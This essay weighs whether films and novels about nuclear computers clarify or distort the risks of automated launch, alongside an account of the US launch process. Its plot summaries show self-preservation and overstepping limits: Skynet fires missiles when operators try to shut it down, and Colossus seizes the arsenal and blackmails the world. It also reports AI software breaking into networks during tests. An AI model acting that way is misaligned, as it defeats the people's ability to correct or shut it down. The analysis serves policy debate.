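# Whether fiction about nuclear computers clarifies or distorts the real risks of automated launch

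## How a nuclear launch is decided, and what the stories show going wrong

Fiction about nuclear computers is a small genre of novels and films, dating from the early 1960s, in which a machine starts a nuclear war or brings one close. Its best-known works include *Fail-Safe*, in which a faulty part sends American bombers towards Moscow, and the *Terminator* films, in which a defence network attacks the people who built it. Some critics hold that these stories have led the public, and some officials, to fear the wrong thing. Others credit them with showing a mass audience how a false alarm could lead to war. The dangers at issue are automated launch, in which a computer starts nuclear use without a further human decision, and the less clear-cut ways a computer could mislead the people who do decide.

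In each story, the launch process fails at a particular point, and a viewer who does not know the process cannot tell whether that failure is likely. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their launch processes differ. The American process is the best documented, and the best-known works depict it.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that it includes 204 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four functions: detecting and characterising an attack, bringing the president and senior advisers together, sending an authenticated order, and keeping control of whatever forces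 survive. The definition of NC3 in the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) requires it to make an authorised launch possible and an unauthorised or accidental one impossible throughout.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

A launch decision can begin with the military waking up the president, because sensors report an attack, or with the president waking up the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) borrows this distinction from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Cold War planners built the process around a surprise Soviet strike, in which the military would wake up the president. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for the present-day version of that scenario, a Russian missile attack in which the first warheads explode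 on American soil 27 to 30 minutes after launch.

**Sensors.** Machines are the first to detect a launch. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System monitor the whole surface of the Earth for the heat of large rocket motors, and they send data to ground stations within about a minute of a launch. Computers there process it and send reports to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Satellites, radars and the centres that process their data make up early warning, the part of NC3 that detects and assesses missile launches.

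Most of what the satellites detect is harmless to the United States. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, reports that the Colorado base that operates them detects between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and that a regional war can produce hundreds in a day. Hayes worked from a 2011 STRATCOM manual, which the command released with deletions and may since have replaced. The manual divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from aurora, solar glare and known satellites), discrimination (working out whether the missile threatens anyone the United States cares about) and notification of the command centres.

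The manual treats the balance between catching every launch and reporting things that are not launches as adjustable, and says the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning of attack when there is none, and a missed attack is a false negative. Tuning a given sensor to avoid one generally means accepting more of the other. Against short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, US commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. But for warning of an attack on North America, the manual requires "unambiguous" information, and repeats this so often that Hayes thinks the expectation is close to delusional.

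Radar is supposed to settle doubts about what the heat sensors detect. From about ten minutes after launch, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can pick up the missiles in mid-flight. Operators call this comparison of heat and radar data dual phenomenology. The two methods rely on different physics, so a fault that causes a false reading in one should not affect the other. But a president under pressure could decide before the radar data arrives, as Knight-Boyle points out. The software that handles all this data may also be brittle, meaning it tends to fail abruptly on inputs or conditions that its designers did not foresee.

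By the fourth minute of Blair's timeline, warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Computers supply the tracks and predicted points of impact. People weigh these against intelligence and the state of the world, since a single blip means something different during a crisis.

The warning computers provide decision support, meaning software that sorts data, assesses threats or recommends actions while a person decides. Users may rely on its output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). Procedure offers some protection against physical slips. Hayes found that at the stations that warn of missile attacks on forces overseas, an operator in peacetime has to take two separate actions to release a report.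 In a crisis, the site commander may drop the second action.

If confidence is medium or high, the command centres start an emergency conference by telephone or video, and the president joins between the fourth and the ninth minute. Computers carry the call but don't determine who speaks on it. Accounts differ on how orderly the process is. Blair said the head of STRATCOM might simply ring the president's mobile phone. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, described to Knight-Boyle a formal procedure in which officers consult increasingly senior people and add the president when the evidence calls for it. In a massive surprise attack, he said, they would add the president at once. A dozen or so senior figures, including the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part only if they reach a line in time, and Blair noted that in exercises and real events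 some have not.

The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses in roughly a minute. The president then has until about the seventeenth minute to decide. No law requires the president to consult anyone, and no adviser can veto the decision. Much of the planning is done years in advance. Military planners match weapons to targets, lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict, and STRATCOM keeps the resulting options current, for example by removing a Russian silo that no longer exists. A simplified list of the options, which a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a chain restaurant's breakfast menu, is kept in a briefcase called the "football". A military aide carries it wherever the president goes.

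The decision is urgent because the president has the option to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after an attack is detected but before its warheads land. American land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions Russia knows, so a president who waits may lose them. Waiting is still lawful and possible. Blair (2007) described much of the decision process as quasi-automatic, a matter of going to war by checklist, and he meant the people in it as well as the equipment. In a later article criticising the launch protocol, he compared the president to a conductor on a runaway train and argued that the protocol could push a president into "retaliating" against a false alarm.

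To give the order, the president proves their identity by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit". This code does not launch anything, despite the common talk of presidents carrying "the nuclear codes". Pentagon staff turn the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The message goes to submarines, bombers and missile crews at the same time. Blair placed this transmission between the eighteenth and twentieth minutes, and wrote in a footnote that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The purpose of the unlocking codes is relevant to several of the films. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, past reforms sought to ensure that neither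 a rogue commander nor a mistake in a silo, submarine or bomber could launch a weapon without authorisation.

Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. The crews type the number of the strike plan into their computers, which assign the targets. They then unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as a vote, and two votes launch the squadron, so the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. The first missile can leave within two minutes of the order. Submarines take longer, twelve minutes according to Lewis in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* and about fifteen according to Knight-Boyle. Nobody can recall a missile in flight.

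STRATCOM tracks both the accuracy of its weapons and the probability that its crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step it requires. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes the figure for crews.

Computers detect, calculate, display, transmit and aim, but no computer in this chain decides to launch. The rule that a person must make or approve the decision to use nuclear weapons is called "human in the loop". The Soviet Union came closer to an exception with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, the system was semi-automatic.

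### Six stories and where each one breaks the chain

Engineers use the term "failure mode" for a particular way a system goes wrong, including its cause and how it leads to harm. The term is also useful for discussing fiction, because it separates what breaks in a story from how frightening the story is.

*Fail-Safe*, the 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, starts with a routine alert over an unidentified aircraft. A component fails in the equipment at headquarters, and a group of American bombers receives a valid code to attack Moscow. The crews have orders to ignore any spoken recall, so they ignore the president's. He finally orders the destruction of New York to persuade the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident.

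In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the equipment works as its makers intended. An insane American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, using a plan meant for use if Washington had been destroyed. The Soviet Union has built, but not yet announced, a doomsday machine that nobody can switch off and that will respond to any nuclear attack by destroying life on the surface of the Earth.

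At the start of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent from a novel by D. F. Jones, the president hands control of the American and allied arsenals to a sealed supercomputer that is supposed never to panic or err. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, demands a link to it, and fires a missile when the two governments cut the connection. The merged machines then take over the world by threatening further strikes, which Colossus explains is meant to end war.

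*WarGames* (1983), by John Badham, opens on a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their keys. Engineers replace them with a computer named WOPR. A teenager looking for video games dials into it and starts a simulation of nuclear war, which the officers at NORAD mistake for a real Soviet attack. They hold back a counterattack long enough for bases on the target list to report that they are unharmed. The computer, still running the simulation, then tries to find the launch codes by brute force.

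In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the war is mostly backstory, which the sequel tells in full. The United States gives control of its strategic defences to a computer network called Skynet, which learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires the American missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in the United States.

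Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows officials responding to a missile attack, with no rogue computer involved. A radar in the Pacific detects a single missile heading for Chicago. Satellites have missed the launch, and officials have about 18 minutes to work out who fired it and what to do. Two interceptors fail. The head of STRATCOM recommends immediate retaliation, a deputy national security adviser urges the president to wait, and the film ends before the president chooses.

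| Work | Trigger | Role of the machine | Role of people | Point in the chain where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Safe* (1962, 1964) | A component fails during an alert | Transmits a valid attack code by mistake | Crews obey the code and disregard the recall | The coded order |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | A general orders an attack on his own authority | Retaliates automatically, exactly as its builders intended | One man starts the war; the rest cannot stop every bomber | An order without the president, then a reply without any human decision |
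| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Two governments cut the link between their computers | Pursues an aim of its own and uses the arsenal for blackmail | Give up control at the start and cannot regain it | The president's decision, which the machine has taken over |
| *WarGames* (1983) | A teenager starts a simulation from outside | Feeds simulated attacks to the screens, then seeks the launch codes | Believe the screens, then wait for confirmation | The warning centre, then the launch crew that the machine has replaced |
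| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* (1984, 1991) | Operators try to switch the system off | Defends itself by starting a war | Hand over control, then panic | The president's decision, which the machine has taken over |
| *A House of Dynamite* (2025) | One missile of unknown origin | Satellites miss the launch; interceptors fail | Argue, without enough time or information | The sensors, then the president's decision |

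Only two of these stories feature a machine that adopts aims its makers did not give it and resists them when they object. Colossus decides that preventing war requires ruling the world, and Skynet decides to survive. In both stories, someone has already removed the president and the crews from the launch chain, so the machine can launch without anyone else's agreement.

The machines in *Fail-Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *A House of Dynamite* have no motives of their own. A part breaks, a device carries out its instructions to the letter, or a sensor misses something, and people contribute to the harm by doing more or less what their training or office requires. Even the mad general in *Dr. Strangelove* depends on dozens of sane airmen who follow a correctly formatted order.

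*WarGames* is harder to place because writers on either side of the dispute can cite it. WOPR speaks, learns and tries to get the launch codes against the wishes of everyone in the room, so it seems to have a will of its own. Yet it is pursuing the goal its programmers gave it, to win the game, and it bears them no grudge. It cannot tell a simulated war from a real one. It stops trying to launch the missiles after playing enough noughts and crosses to learn that some games have no winner.

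## The case that the stories distort the risks

Steffan Puwal, who teaches medical physics at Oakland University in Michigan, published one of the most direct attacks on these films in NATO Review, the alliance's policy magazine, in April 2024. Members of the US Congress had recently introduced a bill to ban AI from nuclear weapons systems, and President Biden had signed an executive order on the subject. Puwal attributed this rush to a misunderstanding of AI "more informed by popular fiction than by popular science". In Oakland University's *Physics professor publishes NATO Review article on use of AI* (2024), he added that people had written a lot about the risks of AI in nuclear systems but less about its benefits.

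Several other writers share the complaint, and between them they make four independent claims. The first is that the stories place the danger in a machine's intentions. The second is that they place it at the moment of launch. The third is that they blame a single villain or hacker, when real accidents have several ordinary causes. The fourth is that they skew debate, either towards banning useful tools or towards dismissing every warning as science fiction. This last claim needs a different kind of evidence, because a film can misrepresent the risks without changing anyone's vote.

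### Failures without a motive

Puwal writes that *Terminator 2*, *WarGames* and *Colossus* all feature a machine capable of independent thought, which researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and therefore of "independent objectives and ulterior motives". He agrees that such a machine would be worrying, but writes that none exists and that some researchers doubt one ever will. A chatbot can pass for a person in conversation without thinking for itself.

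Simon Thorne (2026), in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, writes that for the Skynet story to come true, today's systems would have to become generally intelligent, develop goals of their own and gain control over the physical world. Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, calls these steps large and unproven, and points out that a catastrophe requires none of them. Machines "just have to be wrong – and trusted by the humans in charge". His example is a report from spring 2026, written with a chatbot, that wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear weapons components and led US forces to prepare to board it.

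Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, uses the same incident to criticize the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their software broke into other companies' networks during tests, and people in the industry took this as a sign that computers would soon have bad intentions. Biddle, who writes for The Intercept, compares the tests to a demonstration of a guided missile that veers off course after somebody fires it. In his view, the industry is so preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays that it has ignored a real one that nearly happened under human supervision.

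Those break-ins are a problem for Puwal, who wrote two years earlier, when it was easier to treat a machine that defies its makers as purely fictional. Biddle's comparison preserves the claim by separating unwanted behaviour from malice. But WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, has no malice either. Puwal lists it among the machines with motives, while Vox's *How AI might actually start a nuclear war* (2025) attributes its near-war to a miscommunication. Only Colossus and Skynet are therefore clear cases for the claim about intentions.

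A defender of the claim can answer that Skynet is the machine people remember. Joshua Keating, who covers foreign policy for Vox, makes this point in a Lawfare podcast episode, Anderson, Keating and Patja's *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (2026), noting that articles on AI and nuclear weapons often carry a picture of the Terminator with glowing red eyes.

### Errors that enter before the launch decision

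In *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*, Keating (2025) calls a rogue AI that kills everyone "for now at least, a far-fetched fear". He argues that people should worry instead about a person consulting an AI about whether to launch. Armed forces are interested in software that picks threats out of sensor data and lists possible responses. A president could keep sole authority over the launch and still base the decision on a mistake that such software had made minutes earlier. On the podcast, Keating asked Anderson what a human in the loop means "if the human is getting all their information from AI".

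Where the error occurs matters because, on Blair's timeline, the warning teams report before the president joins the conference. A mistaken warning would reach the president already approved by two command centres, and a rule about who gives the launch order would not catch the mistake.

Keating also worries about whether the officials in charge understand how their AI works and how it will affect their decisions. Popverse's *What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite* quotes him saying that the films "fall a little short" because they dwell instead on a superintelligent machine seizing the weapons. *A House of Dynamite* begins with satellites missing a launch, although Popverse presents it as a contest between humans and a machine. Keating wants people to think about this sort of early failure.

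Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, takes the claim furthest. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision, now or later, so the part of the process that the films dramatise is the safest from AI. His technical reasons are that an enemy could manipulate an AI by feeding it false data, and that there is no data from past nuclear exchanges to train one on.

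His main reason is political. He writes that leaders would not defer to an AI on a Supreme Court nomination, let alone on the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry. An autocrat would be even less willing to defer, and China already reserves the launch decision for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

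Singer also thinks that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for conventional war, to track thousands of moving targets and strike them quickly. Nuclear targets are large, and planners have mostly chosen them in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

Singer fears that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war by intensifying arms races, confusing leaders about what is happening and guiding new weapons that leave less time to respond. He argues that "cinematic threat narratives" draw research money and policy attention away from these dangers. He does not object to stories in general. He runs a company called Useful Fiction, and he uses *A House of Dynamite* twice in the essay to illustrate his argument.

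A reader replying beneath Singer's essay agrees with most of it but finds two gaps. The reader doubts that a leader would refuse to consult an AI that was better informed than any human adviser, even as one adviser among many. Singer answers this only in part. He says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment, but Keating worries about advice that has already shaped that judgment. The reader also doubts that retaliation will stay free of automation, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Singer's political argument is weakest here, because a leader who arranges for missiles to launch after their own death gives up no power that they could otherwise have used.

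Keating and Singer are not independent sources. Keating's 2025 article quotes Singer's line that the good news is that AI won't kill you with a nuclear weapon soon, and the bad news is that it may make humans more likely to. Singer's essay opens with a version of the same line.

### One culprit in place of several causes

A plot works better with a culprit, such as a mad general, a teenager with a modem or a computer that becomes conscious. Thorne's account of the Chinese ship is duller. People were involved throughout, and they "simply became another stage through which the error was passed". A chatbot writes fluently whether or not it is right, and once somebody formats its answer as an official report, colleagues trust it more than they should.

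Keating gives a non-nuclear example from the 2026 war with Iran. After a strike hit a school in Minab, reporters tried to establish whether AI had helped select the target. Keating wanted to know too, but he told Anderson it mattered more that somebody had apparently given the targeting system outdated information showing the school as a military site, and that the Pentagon was loosening its rules for protecting civilians. If AI did play a part, removing it would have left both problems in place.

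The remedy depends on how many causes the danger has. The obvious remedy for a single machine or intruder is to disconnect the machine or keep the intruder out, but dealing with stale data, hurried analysts and a report that nobody checked is more tedious and never finishes. Thorne proposes work of this kind, labeling everything an AI produces and testing it against independent sources before acting on it.

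### Bans and dismissals

Films may have unusual influence on this subject because people have so little real experience to compare them with. Keating said in Vox's 2025 interview that nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there are no veterans to contradict what the films show.

Some critics think this influence pushes people towards bans. The Scientific American opinion piece *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* makes the kind of argument Puwal objects to. It gives its goal as "no Skynet. Ever." and calls for robust laws to keep humans in nuclear decisions.

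Puwal's most concrete worry is about the wording of a hurried ban. The bill he discusses defined an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Since the early 1970s, the United States has had missiles that carry several warheads and direct each one onto its own path after launch, with no operator involved. Puwal asks whether the bill might outlaw them by accident. It's a fair legal question, but redrafting one sentence could probably settle it, because people choose those targets beforehand. The example shows that definitions matter, but not that a film influenced this one.

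In *Panic about overhyped AI risk could lead to the wrong kind of regulation*, Kaushik and Korda describe a case of a story passing for evidence. Several news outlets, including Vox, reported that an Air Force drone in a simulation had tried to kill its operator because the operator was interfering with its mission. The simulation never happened, and the official who had described it later said it was only a thought experiment.

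The stories also hinder military research. In *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI*, Connolly, then at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued that the image of the killer robot, together with the government's own secrecy, had made it harder for the Pentagon to work with technology companies. The public distrusts military AI but happily talks to Siri. Connolly noted that the military was mostly using AI for menial work such as sifting drone footage. Her subject is military AI in general, so her argument applies to nuclear systems only by extension.

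The films can also make warnings easier to dismiss. When Keating visited Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, several people assured him they were not building Skynet. A former head of STRATCOM has said the same about WOPR. These denials are presumably true, but they don't cover the software that sorts warning data or recommends options. Similarly, Puwal argues at length that the machines in films don't exist, but his article never mentions false alarms or people misreading a screen.

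Puwal concedes that inaccurate fiction can prompt serious thought. H. G. Wells misunderstood explosive yield and half-life in a novel that Puwal calls *The Last War*, but Puwal recognises its plot in the scenarios that the strategist Herman Kahn used as a starting point for *On Thermonuclear War*. He thinks Kahn's later *On Escalation*, which drew on empirical evidence, is arguably the more important book.

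### The same complaint with opposite advice

Puwal concludes that banning AI from nuclear defences "is a bad idea". He expects AI to make nuclear weapons more accurate, which would let the United States deter its enemies with fewer of them and perhaps give up some land-based missiles. Failing that, AI targeting could serve as a bargaining chip in arms talks. Most of this concerns how a weapon finds its target, so a ban that covered only the decision to launch would preserve nearly all the benefits he describes.

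In his 2019 essay *Bad Idea*, Bryce Farabaugh, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the machine that seizes the nuclear arsenal a "tired trope" but still argues against integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communications. He was answering a proposal for an American "dead hand", whose proponents said that faster and stealthier weapons would leave leaders too little time. Farabaugh grants that they may be right about the time, but he rejects their remedy because people have caught dangerous machine errors before, notably in 1979 and 1983, and a fully automatic system would remove that human check.

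Farabaugh also doubts that anyone could say what level of confidence to require of the machine. When a test of Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, not the 95 per cent it suggested for police work. Farabaugh asks what threshold would be high enough for nuclear weapons. But his objection is narrower than his title suggests, since he can imagine AI guarding nuclear materials, defending against hackers and even supporting some decisions.

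Like Puwal, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Tech Apocalypse Panic is Driven by AI Boosters, Military Tacticians, and Movies* names *WarGames* and *The Terminator* among the sources of the panic. But it proposes denying computers the ability to launch devastating weapons, which is close to the policy Puwal wrote to oppose.

The remaining critics have other proposals. Singer dismisses measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic" and would prioritize limits on hypersonic weapons. Keating regards the existing pledges of human control as an easy first step and wants governments to negotiate how much further AI may go. Biddle wants the Department of Defense to face more questions.

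Puwal and Farabaugh can disagree this much because criticizing films only rules out certain fears. It doesn't establish how reliable the software is, and they disagree about that. Puwal expects AI to make weapons more precise, while Farabaugh expects it to make mistakes. Either essay could drop its film references without weakening its recommendation.

### What would have to be true

This view holds only if these critics are right that past nuclear scares were ordinary faults, mostly in sensing and analysis, with more than one cause and no machine pursuing its own aims. Future failures would also have to resemble past ones, which is less certain since the break-ins of 2026 than it was when Puwal wrote. Singer would have to be right that governments will keep the launch decision in human hands, including for retaliation after the leaders are dead. Outsiders would also need to have little chance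 of causing a war through a computer. Otherwise, stories about hackers are a better guide to the risks than these critics claim.

The critics have to show that people learned the wrong lesson from the films and that this did harm. They offer very little evidence of either. Puwal writes that the misunderstanding "appears" to come from fiction, but names no legislator who relied on a film. Singer lists more than half a dozen organisations that have funded research on AI and nuclear war, but a foundation can pay for such research without having Skynet in mind. A member of Congress might also support a ban on automated launch simply because software fails. To show distortion, the critics would need cases in which officials neglected a more likely danger because they had prepared for the one in a film.

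## The case that the stories clarify the risks

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) complained that a reader who wanted to know how a nuclear war might start by accident learned more from novelists than from analysts. Thomas Schelling was an analyst himself, a Harvard economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation. He thought most of the novels were sketchy but made an exception for *Red Alert*, a paperback by Peter George that Stanley Kubrick later turned into *Dr. Strangelove*. In the novel, a general in the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers, manoeuvres his country into attacking the Soviet Union. Schelling wrote that no available nonfiction on how a war might start was as thoughtful.

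His essay anticipates much of what later writers have said in defence of nuclear fiction. They make four separate claims: that imagined nuclear wars are among the few available to study, that several stories describe mechanisms that exist, that a story with an unlikely cause can still point to a good safeguard, and that novels and films let the public discuss systems that governments kept secret.

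### A war that nobody has fought

No one, including experts, has experienced a two-sided nuclear war, so officials use invented cases too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes a day in April 2025 when more than 60 officials, technical experts and people from civil society worked through scenarios about AI in nuclear command.

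Schelling valued invented cases for showing how an accident could lead to war, though they can't show how likely anything is. He wrote that it is easy to imagine a seagull that looks like a bomber on a radar screen, but much harder to trace how the seagull leads to war. He faulted Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* for making this too easy. In that novel, Albania bombs Naples, somebody bombs Tel Aviv, and a few steps later the great powers are destroying one another. *Red Alert* works through each step. Schelling assumed that George had made up the crucial details about SAC, but he didn't mind because George had made the problem hard.

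Kubrick read the essay when a London newspaper reprinted it, and he and George went to Schelling for advice. Two other nuclear theorists joined them. Long-range missiles had by then become more important than bombers, which made George's plot less plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005) quotes Schelling's memory of the session: "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started." They decided the war couldn't start unless somebody in the Air Force was crazy. The exercise clearly helped them think, but it is awkward for anyone who cites *Dr. Strangelove* as evidence that machines start wars by accident, since three specialists had tried and failed to find a way to start the war without a madman.

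### What the stories got right

John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists said that *Dr. Strangelove* teaches everything there is to know about nuclear strategy. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009), a teaching guide to the film, calls this only a mild overstatement.

The journalist Eric Schlosser has better evidence. He spent six years researching *Command and Control*, his history of American nuclear accidents (Michigan Public, 2014), and argued in 2014 that much of the film was accurate. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of the book, describes its main findings. During the Cold War, the government assured the public that the risk of unauthorised use was negligible, but Schlosser obtained declassified documents in which successive presidents gave generals and admirals, some of them only of middle rank, conditional authority to launch.

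President Kennedy inherited this arrangement from Eisenhower and neither renewed nor revoked it, although his advisers thought it could easily lead to an unauthorised launch. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with the president. The mad general in the film uses a plan meant for a very similar emergency.

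The Soviet half of the plot also has a real counterpart. Blair writes that Soviet leaders refused to share launch authority with their commanders and built a "dead hand" instead. This system, Perimeter, was secret, like the doomsday machine in the film, but by most accounts it was only semi-automatic. The Soviet Union had not yet built it in 1964, so Kubrick made a good guess and did not expose a real system.

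*WarGames* has a precedent. In November 1979, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*, a training exercise on a warning computer looked like a Soviet attack. The same page compares the film general Buck Turgidson to a real admiral, but a resemblance between personalities is much weaker than documentary evidence.

Commentators still return to *WarGames*. In the podcast episode *Nuclear War on Film*, Anderson, Parcover and Wiley (2026) discussed what it and *Dr. Strangelove* get right and wrong about deterrence. The magazine Coda Story treats *WarGames* as a film about fake data, because the officers believe what their screens show. An enemy could insert an invented attack into real sensor data, or hide a real attack behind images of calm. In the film, the computer's inventor persuades the general to hold back with an argument that requires no knowledge of how the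 computer works: the attack makes no sense, because the Soviet Union would be ensuring its own destruction.

The procedures that block recall in *Fail-Safe* match real ones less closely. Schlosser wrote that nobody could have altered, slowed or stopped the American war plan once it was in motion. Blair, a former missile launch officer, corrected him, pointing out that crews kept codes for a termination order in the same safe as the launch codes.

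Even critics of the genre accept the short decision time in *A House of Dynamite* as realistic. Singer, who wants officials to worry less about the AI launches seen in films, uses this film's 18 minutes of deliberation to explain how little time a warning leaves. Blair quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of the US strategic forces, as saying that planners had built a process that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

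### Sidney Hook's objection to *Fail-Safe*

Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, argued in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963) that *Fail-Safe* got its central mechanism wrong. Hook's complaint, as his colleague Kenneth Stern summarised it (Stern and Brustein, 1964), was that the novel spread the idea that a bomber might start a war because the United States lacked a safety precaution that it in fact had.

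Time described the precaution, known as positive control, which required a bomber to turn back at its fail-safe point unless its pilot received an order to proceed. A breakdown in communications would therefore bring the aircraft home. SAC had no machine like the one that fails in the novel. Its attack orders were complex coded messages that required the president's approval and authentication by officers at several levels of command.

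Robert Brustein, the critic who had mocked Hook's pamphlet in a review of *Dr. Strangelove*, replied that nobody needed to refute a cheap fantasy. Hook (1964) answered, correctly, that Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler had presented *Fail-Safe* as true. They wrote in their introduction that it was "unfortunately, a 'true' story" and that the laws of probability assured such an accident in the end. Given unlimited time, that holds for any accident whose yearly probability stays above some fixed level, however small. But readers can't tell from this whether to expect the accident in ten years or ten thousand.

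But positive control only stops crews from attacking when they receive no order, so it does not cover the accident in the novel. The crews in *Fail-Safe* fly on because they receive a signal to attack that matches the secret codes they carry. Time called this a complete reversal of the fail-safe principle, yet in its own plot summary the crews follow the principle correctly. The remaining objection is that no fault could have produced a convincing order. At least one incident makes that harder to believe. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, told Coda Story about an erroneous preliminary launch command that reached Russian missile units. One division command post carried out the procedure, and the others decided that the command had to be a mistake.

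When Hook wrote, his critics already had an example of equipment failing. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller cite a newspaper report about an alert in November 1961. An electronic system failed at the North American warning centre, and for four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under attack. SAC rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around the world. General Power did not alert the president because he suspected a fault in the warning system. The equipment failed much as Burdick and Wheeler feared, and a commander caught the error, as Hook would have expected.

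### The wrong cause and the right safeguard

The Scientific American essay that opens with *The Terminator* also endorses giving leaders more time to decide, a principle from a document that former senator Sam Nunn signed. Extra time would help a president whether the false warning came from an AI or from seagulls, as in Schelling's example, so a story can be right about how to prevent a war even if it is wrong about the cause.

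Schelling wrote that accidents do not cause war, because somebody still has to decide to fight. Preventing war therefore requires both preventing accidents and constraining the decisions that follow them.

The US Navy has a safeguard of this kind. In the 1990s, a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over a radio station that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. According to Blair, the Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an order that arrived unexpectedly. The change was meant to guard against hackers, but crews would also pause if a transmitter malfunctioned or a hostile computer sent the order. Positive control is a much narrower safeguard, because it brings bombers home when the radio fails but does nothing about a false order that passes every check.

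The Air Force did not extend the Navy's rule to its own missile crews, since they might lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack. Schelling had described the underlying problem in 1960. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait for better evidence, while a country that depends on warning must risk either launching on a false alarm or losing its forces to a real attack. So the best general safeguard is easiest to adopt for submarines, which are hard to find, and hardest for silos.

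A direct link to the enemy is also useful whatever has gone wrong. The president in *Fail-Safe* uses one to explain the accident to the Soviet leader. Washington and Moscow had no such link when the novel appeared in 1962. According to Miller (2024), the United States proposed one that December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

Many defenders of the stories have a simpler safeguard in mind, a second person who checks the machine. That person can catch a faulty chip or a hostile program, but only if they look at evidence the machine did not supply and believe that checking is their job. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how, in August 2007, personnel at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly mounted six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under the wings of a bomber, and its pilots flew them to Louisiana thinking they were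 conventional. Nobody double-checked, because everyone assumed that someone else would. Sagan argues that each extra precaution makes a system more complex and can give its operators false confidence.

A second person doesn't help once a machine can launch without one. Colossus and Skynet can already do so by the time their makers object. In those stories, the useful safeguard would have been to refuse to give a computer control of the weapons. People can support that rule without believing that a computer could be conscious.

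### Talking about secret systems

Secrecy kept the facts from senior officials as well as the public. Blair writes that even presidents and defense secretaries were often unaware of how numerous and serious the dangers were. Novelists could write about the subject without a security clearance, and their mistakes sometimes prompted others to publish better information. *Fail-Safe* had sold 280,000 copies when Time attacked it, and in doing so the magazine explained how bombers received their orders and what would happen if communications broke down.

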